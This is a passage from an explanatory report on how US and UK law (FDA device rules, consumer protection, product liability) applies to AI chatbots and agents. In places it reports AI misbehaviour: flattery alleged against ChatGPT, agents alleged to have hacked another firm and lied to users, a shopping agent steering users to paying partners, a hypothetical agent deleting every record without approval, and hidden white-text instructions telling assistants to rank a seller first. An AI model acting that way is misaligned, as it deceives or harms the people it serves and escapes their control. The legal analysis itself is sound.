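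Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to drug capsules in an interview with MedTech Dive, a trade publication. A capsule manufacturer may not want to tell a drug company its recipe, but the FDA needs it to assess the drug. The comparison explains the confidentiality well, but a capsule maker depends on selling to drug companies, while medical devices are probably a small part of a foundation model developer's business. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Enough hospitals or device makers acting together could create that incentive by refusing to buy models without a file.

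### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product before sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company might repeat its benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports this approach. It argues that a study before sale tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid to help such companies, but it is right that a study before sale tests only one version at one moment.

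But monitoring also takes time, and patients are at risk in the meantime. Suppose a product holds 100,000 conversations a month and clinicians review 1% of them. They would need 30 months to review 30,000. If the product made a serious error in 1 conversation in 5,000, reviewers would take five months on average to find the first one, and by then about 100 patients would have received bad advice. Some of those patients might complain sooner, but many would not know that the advice was wrong. Relying on monitoring therefore makes more sense for products that advise on rashes than for those that advise on strokes.

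Lenz notes that the FDA offered a similar trade in earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The agency is now trying something close to it in a pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, participants can collect real-world data without first getting the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

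### Does the FDA have the power to do this?

The FDA says the paper does not address whether the agency's existing legal authority covers these ideas or whether they would need new legislation. Lenz thinks the suggestions for testing before sale fit existing processes, but that those for monitoring after sale may require new powers. Existing quality rules call for new verification when a company changes a design, but a generative product's performance can drift without a distinct change. The FDA can already order surveillance of some devices whose failure would probably have serious consequences, but that power does not cover routine monitoring of every generative product.

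Change control plans are only a partly encouraging precedent. They spared companies repeated applications, so companies had little reason to challenge the FDA's authority to accept them. But a company forced to pay clinicians to review conversations for years might well go to court. The FDA could reduce that risk by letting companies choose monitoring in return for less testing before sale.

Industry and doctors disagreed about whether the rules needed to change before the paper appeared. In *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, Al-Faruque (2025) reported that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, thought the FDA's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. AdvaMed has also opposed universal monitoring requirements for AI devices, according to MedTech Dive.

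### What commenters told the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The American Medical Association called for oversight in proportion to risk, which is broadly what the FDA proposes. The Chamber supported rigorous evaluation but wanted the FDA to develop the standards with industry and standards bodies. It also argued that the grid should guide how much evidence a company needs but should not create new legal classes, since statute already determines those. It objected to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it, which the FDA does because it thinks patients are less able to check the output.

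*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. The groups argued that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. That is a good reason to make the companies do the main testing, but a hospital knows things that they don't, such as which patients it treats and how its staff use the product. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that companies should supply products that keep working, but that this is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the tools too.

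All of these proposals concern medical devices, and Covington notes that the FDA does not say in the paper which generative products count as devices. A general chatbot not intended for medical use would still not be subject to any of the ten benchmarks. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health.

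## Does consumer protection law cover agents that sell and agents that buy?

Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead the public or treat it unfairly, and it applies even to general chatbots that no medical regulator checks. It can be extended to AI agents more easily than the rules on bank models or medical devices can, at least when the agent works for the seller. It fits less well when the agent buys for a consumer.

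### A law about results

Consumer law defines its scope by what a business does, not by the tool it uses. Florida's statute applies to "trade or commerce", which includes advertising, offering or providing any good, service or "thing of value". A shop is engaged in trade whether it sells through a leaflet, a salesman or an AI agent.

The duty also concerns the effect on the customer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and the states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer, acting reasonably in the circumstances, about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test generally requires proof that the business meant harm,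 so a court doesn't have to decide what a language model intended.

Britain's equivalent is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It bans misleading statements, misleading omissions, aggressive selling and failures of professional diligence. In most cases the practice must also be likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase they would not otherwise have taken. In law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful.

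Suppose a furniture shop's agent tells a customer that a sofa is the last one in stock when 40 remain. The statement is misleading in both countries, just as it would be from a salesman, and an inspector can check it against the stock list. A regulator or court looks at what the agent said, so nobody has to predict everything it might say. But a company can't tell much beforehand from the word "unfair" about how good its agent has to be.

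### Agents that sell

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. Under this advice, a business is responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A hotel that rents a booking agent from a software company is therefore responsible to its guests for the agent's mistakes, though it may be able to recover the cost from the supplier.

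The CMA recommends four steps, which might look like this for a clothes shop whose agent handles refunds.

| Step | What the shop would do |
|---|---|
| Tell | Say that the customer is dealing with AI, if knowing this might affect the customer's decisions |
| Train | Give the agent the customer's legal rights and the shop's own 60-day returns policy, then test it |
| Monitor | Have someone with experience regularly review its exchanges with customers |
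| Refine | Correct its instructions quickly if it starts refusing returns after 30 days |

The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may make it compensate customers. If a shop with a turnover of £50 million used an agent that wrongly refused 300 refunds of £40 each, customers would lose £12,000, but the shop could in theory be fined £5 million. The CMA can impose such fines without first going to court. *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, points out that these powers apply to an agent's conduct in the same way as to a person's.

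The CMA's advice is less clear about how closely people have to watch an agent. In one passage the CMA tells businesses to keep a human in the loop who is "actively checking" that the agent's decisions are correct. If this meant checking every decision, a business would save little by using an agent. But in its worked examples the CMA asks only for regular review, which seems more practical.

Comparing an agent to an employee can also understate how many customers one mistake affects. A new shop assistant who misunderstands the returns policy misleads a few customers before a colleague notices, while an agent can give the same wrong answer to every customer overnight. The CMA partly accounts for this by asking businesses to act especially fast when an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones.

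### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on a sales chatbot comes from Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt flew at the normal fare and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused because another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after travel.

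In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

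The case is limited support for the claim that companies are responsible for their agents, though people often cite it as proof. It was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned negligent misrepresentation (careless false statements), not a consumer statute. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably much simpler than today's agents. But the airline's argument would hardly be stronger for a more capable system, because letting businesses avoid liability by having software speak for them would most benefit the most careless ones.

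### What the FTC has done

The FTC has been more willing to act on false claims about AI than on harm that AI tools might do. It brought an ordinary advertising case against DoNotPay, alleging that the company had never tested whether the "robot lawyer" it advertised performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

The FTC went further in its 2024 case against Rytr, the maker of a writing assistant. It alleged that Rytr had acted unfairly by supplying a tool that could write detailed product reviews with no basis in the user's experience. Rytr accepted an order to stop. In December 2025 the agency, under new leadership, set the order aside, finding that the complaint had not met the statute's requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. The reversal is defensible, because many tools with legitimate uses can also produce fake reviews. But it suggests that the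 FTC will be slow to use the unfairness test against the maker of a general-purpose agent merely because customers might misuse it.

Children are a partial exception. In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes. The article adds that state attorneys general had made clear they wouldn't wait for the federal government to act, and describes Kentucky's complaint as a template other states could adapt to their own statutes.

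### The states sue OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. New York and California were leading a separate multistate investigation of the company that month, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, and Texas sued on 23 October.

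According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each is in its own state's court. The states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds, and also that it collected children's data without proper consent. Because ten states are now suing in ten courts, judges may well reach different answers on the same facts. Each state has to prove only that OpenAI broke that state's consumer law, and none of those laws needed new wording to cover a chatbot.

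The states also have a recent success to follow. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

Most of the allegations concern conversations, but the states also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked other companies and lied to users. Consumer law is poorly suited to these accusations about agents. When one of OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems in July, the victim was not a customer who had relied on an advertisement. A state can argue that OpenAI misled its own customers about how safely it tests its models, but that claim would address the advertising rather than the break-in. Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents, which may show whether a court is willing to look beyond misleading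 advertising.

### Florida's complaint, test by test

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of unfairness and deception, among other things. The table matches its main allegations about design and marketing to the tests.

| What Florida alleges | Test | What Florida would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters users, agrees with them and prolongs conversations | Unfairness | Substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh |
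| It says "I" and imitates emotion | Deception | A reasonable user would probably be misled into thinking it has human characteristics |
| The free version does not check users' ages | Unfairness | The same three points, for children and their parents |
| OpenAI promises adequate safety testing but cuts it short to release products sooner | Deception | The promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, to their detriment |
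| Advertisements show complex tasks and omit that ChatGPT makes mistakes | Deception | The omission was likely to mislead, despite any warnings elsewhere |

On flattery, Florida can cite OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that a version of its GPT-4o model had given responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission is good evidence that the problem existed, but OpenAI withdrew that version within days, which makes it harder to argue that the company wanted the behaviour. The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as it said no. That figure proves little by itself, since most requests to a chatbot are harmless and "yes" is often the right answer.

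The allegation about human characteristics looks weaker for adults, most of whom know that ChatGPT is software. Florida replies that some users who know this may still believe they are talking to something aware. The claim about testing may be the easiest to prove if internal documents show that staff considered the tests inadequate, because a court could then compare what OpenAI said with what it knew.

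Florida can also fall back on an older, looser test of unfairness that its courts have used. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. A state can stretch that description to fit almost any alarming product, which makes the rule hard to obey.

OpenAI has so far answered the states mostly in general terms. In a statement on the eight suits, quoted in Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders. In private suits over a university shooting, it argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party'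 Crime*.

In August the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections, and Fortune notes that the eight states' allegations may all predate it. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, said in October that some of those protections don't work as intended. Protections that work would weaken the case for a court order governing future conduct, but they wouldn't excuse earlier breaches.

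OpenAI's first move in the Florida case was to transfer it to federal court on 2 July, arguing that the count on children's data depended on federal privacy law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The dispute took about ten weeks and did not resolve whether ChatGPT is deceptive.

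The size of any penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Florida's statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the state alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If a court treated each of 20,000 children as a violation, the maximum would be $200 million. If it instead counted 50 misleading advertisements, the maximum would be $500,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI.

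### Court orders that work like licences

Florida and Texas want restrictions on OpenAI as well as money. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida asked in September for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Texas wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026).

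Consumer law normally works after the harm, but an order of this kind would create a check before sale. The check would be odd because the expert would have no list of tests from a legislature, the requirement would apply to only one company, and judges in different states could appoint experts who disagree. OpenAI says it wants policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". Any company sued first would have reason to say this, but OpenAI is right on this point. A court can more easily stretch "unfair" to condemn a particular product than design a permanent approval system for future ones.

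### When the agent does the shopping

In all of these cases, a person reads the message and may be misled. When an agent buys for someone, that person no longer reads the message, but the legal test is still what an average or reasonable human would have thought.

Suppose a hotel site falsely claims that only one room is left and shows a countdown clock. This is a dark pattern, a design that pushes people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. An agent may accept the claim and book at once instead of comparing prices, even though the clock puts no pressure on it. The hotel would have little defence in saying that it fooled only software, because the test is whether the page was likely to mislead the average consumer, and people read the same page. The existing test therefore protects the agent's user as long as the trick also works on humans.

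Consumer protection law is harder to apply to a trick that works only on software, such as hiding white text on a white background that tells AI assistants to rank a seller's product first. On a narrow reading, this misleads no consumer because no human sees the text. A regulator could reply that the shopper still received a corrupted recommendation and bought the product because of it. In Britain, the regulator could also argue that the seller targeted people who use agents, because a court applying the Act would then consider the average member of that group. Both arguments seem sound, but shoppers couldn't rely on either until a court accepted it.

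Disclosure rules raise a different problem when an agent does the buying. Consumer law requires sellers to put important terms where people will notice them. An agent reads small print as easily as a headline, and could take in far more than a person would, but it may not pass the terms on to the customer. If an agent reads that a room is non-refundable and books it without telling its user, the hotel has still done what the law requires. Making the hotel use larger print wouldn't help, because the agent had already read the terms.

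Consent is the most awkward of the three. Under British regulations of 2013, an online shop must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, usually by pressing a clearly labelled button. Otherwise the order doesn't bind the consumer. Read literally, this could mean that a consumer whose agent presses the button has acknowledged nothing and isn't bound by any purchase. Shops would then have good reason to block agents, and some already dispute agents' right to use their sites. A more sensible reading is that a customer who tells an agent to buy running shoes for up to £90 has acknowledged in advance the obligation to pay within that limit. It would still be unclear whether the customer was bound to pay for a £140 pair.

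The same regulations reduce the problem for many goods, because a customer usually has 14 days to cancel an online order. The customer could return the running shoes, but the right to cancel generally doesn't cover a hotel room booked for a particular weekend. Travel is one of the things people most often suggest buying through agents.

The American test for unfairness has a similar difficulty, because a seller may argue that the user could reasonably have avoided the loss by approving each purchase. That is true of almost any loss an agent causes, but people use agents so that they don't have to check each purchase. If courts accept the argument, the test will give less protection to people who use agents than to people who shop for themselves.

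### An agent that favours its maker's partners

The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper published with the guidance, warns that a shopping agent may not be a "faithful servant", because its provider might steer users towards less suitable products that earn the provider more. Personalised steering is hard to notice, since each user gets a different recommendation and has nothing to compare it with.

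When an agent buys for a user, the user is a customer of both the shop and the agent's provider. The shop may have done nothing wrong, but the provider is also a business dealing with the public, and the CMA says that an agent that misleads or pressures consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to break the law. A provider that charges users nothing is probably covered too. Florida's complaint argues that ChatGPT is covered because its users give valuable data in exchange for the service.

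Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, one for £80 and the other for £86, and the more expensive shop pays the agent's provider a 10% commission. If the agent buys there, the user loses £6 and will probably never find out. Over a million such purchases, users lose £6 million. Private lawsuits are a weak remedy when each person loses so little, but a regulator can test whether the agent favours partners that pay commission. It could send the agent 1,000 requests for products that a partner and a rival sell at the same price. An unbiased agent would choose the partner about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 choices would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The provider might say that its partner delivers faster, and the regulator would have to check that, but it wouldn't need to know how the model works.

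In its guidance, the CMA gives the example of an agent that compares deals, and asks the business to disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. Disclosure works reasonably well when the user chooses from a list, but less well when the agent makes the purchase itself, because a notice given in the terms of service months earlier is unlikely to affect what the agent buys that day.

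Disclosure also has limits, because consumer law forbids a business to mislead its customers but does not generally require it to put their interests first. A provider that tells users its agent buys only from paying partners may comply with the law even if the user could have done better elsewhere. Under Regulation Best Interest, an American brokerage that recommends a fund must act in its customer's best interest, and British firms that arrange insurance have a similar duty. Consumer law has no general equivalent for an agent that buys headphones or books a hotel room.

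The CMA's research paper starts by saying that agents raise new questions about whether current protections are fit for purpose, but concludes that existing law provides "a strong foundation". The CMA also thinks sweeping regulation would be wrong for Britain. In an illustrative case study of a shopping and finance agent, it lists safeguards such as mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions, audit logs and clear liability if the agent acts outside its instructions. Clear liability would help users a great deal, but no general rule of consumer law currently spells it out.

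The paper also points out that users may find it hard to switch agents. An agent that has learned a household's tastes, bills and budgets over several years is more useful than a new one, and its provider may not let the user transfer that information to a competitor. The CMA therefore favours open standards and data that consumers can move between services. A shopper who can switch easily has some protection against a biased agent even if nobody can prove the bias.

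The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also uses an average-consumer test. In 2025 the European Commission consulted on a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with dark patterns and other manipulative design. The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers and scholars, has drafted model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. The rules would keep consumer law in force when an assistant concludes the contract, adapt sellers' duties to inform buyers to software, and protect users against manipulation by the assistant. Unlike the average-consumer test, the protection against manipulation would apply directly to the assistant's provider and wouldn't depend on how a person would have understood the shop's page.

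## Is a chatbot or agent a product under American liability law?

Unlike consumer protection law, product liability law covers harm from defective products even if the seller described them honestly. In most American states, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful, a rule called strict liability. But someone hurt by a service usually has to prove that the provider was careless. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against a chatbot company proceed, but the case settled before an appeals court could review her reasoning.

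### What turns on the word "product"

Suppose a bottle of lemonade explodes in a shopper's hand. To win a negligence claim, the shopper has to show that the bottler was careless. Under strict liability, the shopper only has to show that the bottle was defective when it left the factory and that the defect caused the injury. The shop that sold the bottle may be liable too. The usual justification is that the companies that profit from a product can make it safer and spread the cost of accidents through its price.

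The gap between strict liability and negligence is narrower when the complaint is about a design. Courts often judge a design by asking whether a safer one was practical, which is close to asking whether the designer was careful. Strict liability still helps the plaintiff, who doesn't have to prove what the product's engineers knew or did. If the court decides that a chatbot or agent isn't a product, the plaintiff can usually still sue for negligence, and most people who sue AI companies claim both.

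Courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) adds that courts have typically viewed it as a service. Many states follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, which gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but doesn't define the word. A later edition covers tangible goods and other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way. A court could treat an agent as a product under that wording but wouldn't have to.

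### An aeronautical chart and a mushroom guide

The main analogies come from two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1964 an airliner crashed while approaching Las Vegas. Jeppesen had published a chart that showed the approach from above and from the side. The two drawings appeared to be to the same scale, but they weren't. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) the court treated the chart as a product and upheld a finding that it was defective, even though its words and figures were correct.

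In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms when they picked some to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents because they were ideas and expression, and the fear of being sued might stop people from publishing them. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, by comparing a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use one. It also remarked in passing that software might count as a product if it fails to yield the result for which it was designed.

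A chatbot can resemble either the mushroom book or the compass. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's bad medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His complaint is much like the mushroom pickers', since he says he read something false and acted on it. An agent that updates a database is closer to the compass, because its user wants a job done and may never read anything it writes.

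### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking with AI characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, began using it in April 2023. According to her complaint, he became dependent on it, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a character based on a television series. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

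The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. In an *Order* issued on 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed, including those for strict liability and negligence. She did not decide whether the app had caused the boy's death.

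Conway accepted that courts generally don't treat ideas, images or words as products. One court had rejected a claim over the video game Mortal Kombat for that reason. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. That claim concerned a defect in the app itself rather than any idea the app conveyed.

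Conway found that Garcia's complaints concerned both the app's content and its design. The content complaints were about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The design complaints were that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

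This distinction works well for an age check, which a company can add without changing what a character says, but less well for human mannerisms, because a character's "uhm" is part of its speech. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken broadly, that reasoning would turn almost any complaint about content into one about design, since a chatbot's design makes all its conversations possible. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, emphasises the defaults and missing safeguards in the case, which is the safer reading.

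The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment barred all the claims. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she found that the defendants had not shown that a language model's output was speech at all, because they relied on analogies with video games and social media without explaining how the analogies applied. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, so the defendants could raise the argument again with better support.

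Critics thought the judge had avoided the question of whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. FIRE, a free speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* highlights the words "at this stage". Their criticism has some merit, because users read a chatbot's replies for information and ideas, much as they read a book. But even if the replies are protected speech, a court could find that the company should have checked its users' ages.

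Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025 (Rinkerman 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). On 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms, according to Rinkerman's slides (2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view of Florida law and binds no other court.

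### The company that supplies the model

Garcia also claimed that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the company substantially participated in building the part into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and supplied computing services the app needed to run. Conway held that this was enough for the claim to go ahead, though merely using technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough.

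This part of the order may matter more for agents than the part about chatbots, because the company that offers an agent often didn't make the underlying foundation model. If a travel company's agent harms somebody, the foundation model's developer could face a claim as a component maker. The developer would probably reply that a general-purpose model is like steel, which isn't defective just because somebody builds a bad bridge with it. That reply would be weaker if the developer had helped design the agent.

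### How a plaintiff proves a defect

Once a court accepts that something is a product, the plaintiff still has to show that it is defective. American courts use two main tests for design defects, and some states allow either.

Under the consumer expectations test, courts judge whether a product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, rely on this test in their case against OpenAI. It suits failures that anybody can recognise, such as a chair that collapses. California's courts don't use it when people can't tell from everyday experience how safely a product should behave, such as how a car's frame should bend in a particular crash. People's expectations of chatbots are also changing quickly, and someone who has read many stories about AI mistakes may expect little of them.

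The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. In many states, the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. In California, by contrast, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

Language models may fit this test badly because no particular piece of programming produces a particular reply, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does. This is an obstacle for a plaintiff who argues that the model itself should have been designed differently. It matters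 much less if the proposed alternative is a safeguard around the model, such as a limit on what an agent may delete, because ordinary software can enforce that limit regardless of the model's output.

A plaintiff can also claim that the maker failed to warn of a danger. The missing warning must have caused the injury, so the claim fails if the plaintiff already knew of the risk or wouldn't have read the warning. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway found this sufficient without asking for evidence that she usually followed warnings.

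Strict liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its intended design, like the exploding bottle. The plaintiff then doesn't have to propose a better design. If an agent fails disastrously in one run out of 10,000, a court would more likely treat the failure as a design defect, because the software was the same in every run, though a plaintiff might argue that the failed run is equivalent to the bad bottle.

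### An agent that deletes a customer's records

Suppose a flower wholesaler pays $100 a month for an agent and asks it to remove duplicates from a database of 8,000 customers. The agent deletes every record and the only backup. The wholesaler spends $60,000 rebuilding the database and loses $90,000 in profit on missed orders. The wholesaler would have to prove several things to recover the $150,000 from the agent's developer under product liability law.

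| What the wholesaler has to prove | Its likely argument | The developer's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is a product | It is standard software sold to thousands of customers, and the complaint isn't about its words | It is a service that runs on the developer's computers |
| It was defective under consumer expectations | Anybody would expect one copy of each record to survive | Ordinary people have no settled expectations of agents |
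| Or it was defective under risk-utility | It should have asked before deleting in bulk, or kept deleted records for 30 days | Constant checks would make it useless |
| Or its warnings were inadequate | A clear warning would have led the wholesaler to keep a separate backup | The instructions already recommended one |
| The defect caused the loss | The activity log shows the deletion and no request for approval | The wholesaler gave the agent unlimited access |
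| The law compensates this kind of loss | The records were property separate from the agent | The loss is purely financial |

The wholesaler needs to prove only one of the three kinds of defect, and the risk-utility test looks the most promising. Suppose customers run a million such clean-ups a year and 1 in 10,000 ends this way. The 100 disasters would cost $15 million in total, or $15 per clean-up. Asking once for approval before a bulk deletion might take 30 seconds of an employee's time, or about 33 cents at $40 an hour. If it prevented 80% of the disasters, it would save $12 per clean-up.

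The result changes if the agent asks for approval at each of 50 steps. That would cost almost $17 per clean-up, and people would probably start approving without reading. If they caught only 10% of the disasters, the saving would be $1.50. A general demand for more human oversight could fail the test, so the wholesaler has to propose a particular safeguard and show that it works.

The agent may be easier to classify as a product than a chatbot. The argument from *Winter* concerns the communication of ideas, so it hardly applies to an action like deleting a database. The developer can still argue that it provides a service, as a bookkeeper does. But a bookkeeper adapts the work to each client, while the developer supplies the same software to everyone. Charging a monthly fee shouldn't prevent the software from being a product either, at least in Florida, where strict liability also covers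 companies that rent out products.

### The rule against recovering purely financial loss

The last row of the table shows the wholesaler's worst problem. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer generally can't use product liability law to recover money lost because a product worked badly or damaged itself, and has to rely on the contract instead. The Supreme Court reasoned in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines, that businesses can bargain over the risk that a product won't work as expected, and that product liability law exists mainly to protect people and their other property.

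The missed orders are financial loss on almost any view. The records are harder to classify. The wholesaler owned them before it bought the agent, so they look like other property, but courts have often been unwilling to treat lost data like damaged physical property. In *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Missouri law refused to let a pharmacy recover in negligence for data that its computer system had lost. The European Union's new directive expressly covers some lost data, but American product liability law has no such general rule.

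If the wholesaler can sue only under its contract, it may recover very little, because software suppliers often limit their liability to a year's fees, here $1,200. But if an agent deleted a clinic's allergy records and a patient was then given the wrong drug, the rule wouldn't stop the patient from suing for the injury.

Calling an agent a product can work against the buyer. In 2013 Florida's supreme court confined the economic loss rule, which generally bars tort claims for purely financial losses, to product liability cases. A Florida wholesaler might therefore do better to argue that it hired a careless service, though the limits in its contract could still apply. Most failures of business agents will probably cost money without injuring anyone, so this rule may matter more to buyers than the dispute over the word "product".

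### The cases against OpenAI

The lawsuits that could test Conway's reasoning next are about deaths and psychological harm, so they mostly avoid the financial-loss rule. On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together 12 cases against OpenAI from around California, including the Raine family's, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. In seeking coordination, plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that ChatGPT's design was defective because it stored intimate details in a persistent memory, imitated human empathy, flattered users and affirmed their emotions, and pressed them to continue conversations.

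OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs in one of the 12 cases blame an upgrade to the model GPT-4o for the mental illness and suicide of a 23-year-old, Zane Shamblin (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)). A software update is arguably a new version of a product, but the provider's continual changes also make ChatGPT look like a service.

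The February order paused the coordinated cases until a trial judge took over. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither order decides whether ChatGPT is a product.

A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that his family and friends were trying to kill him. OpenAI asked the court to pause or dismiss the case because one of the coordinated cases already concerned the mother's death. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the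 company knew about, and that the risk of violence may differ from the risk of self-harm. A federal court may therefore rule on the product question separately from the California court.

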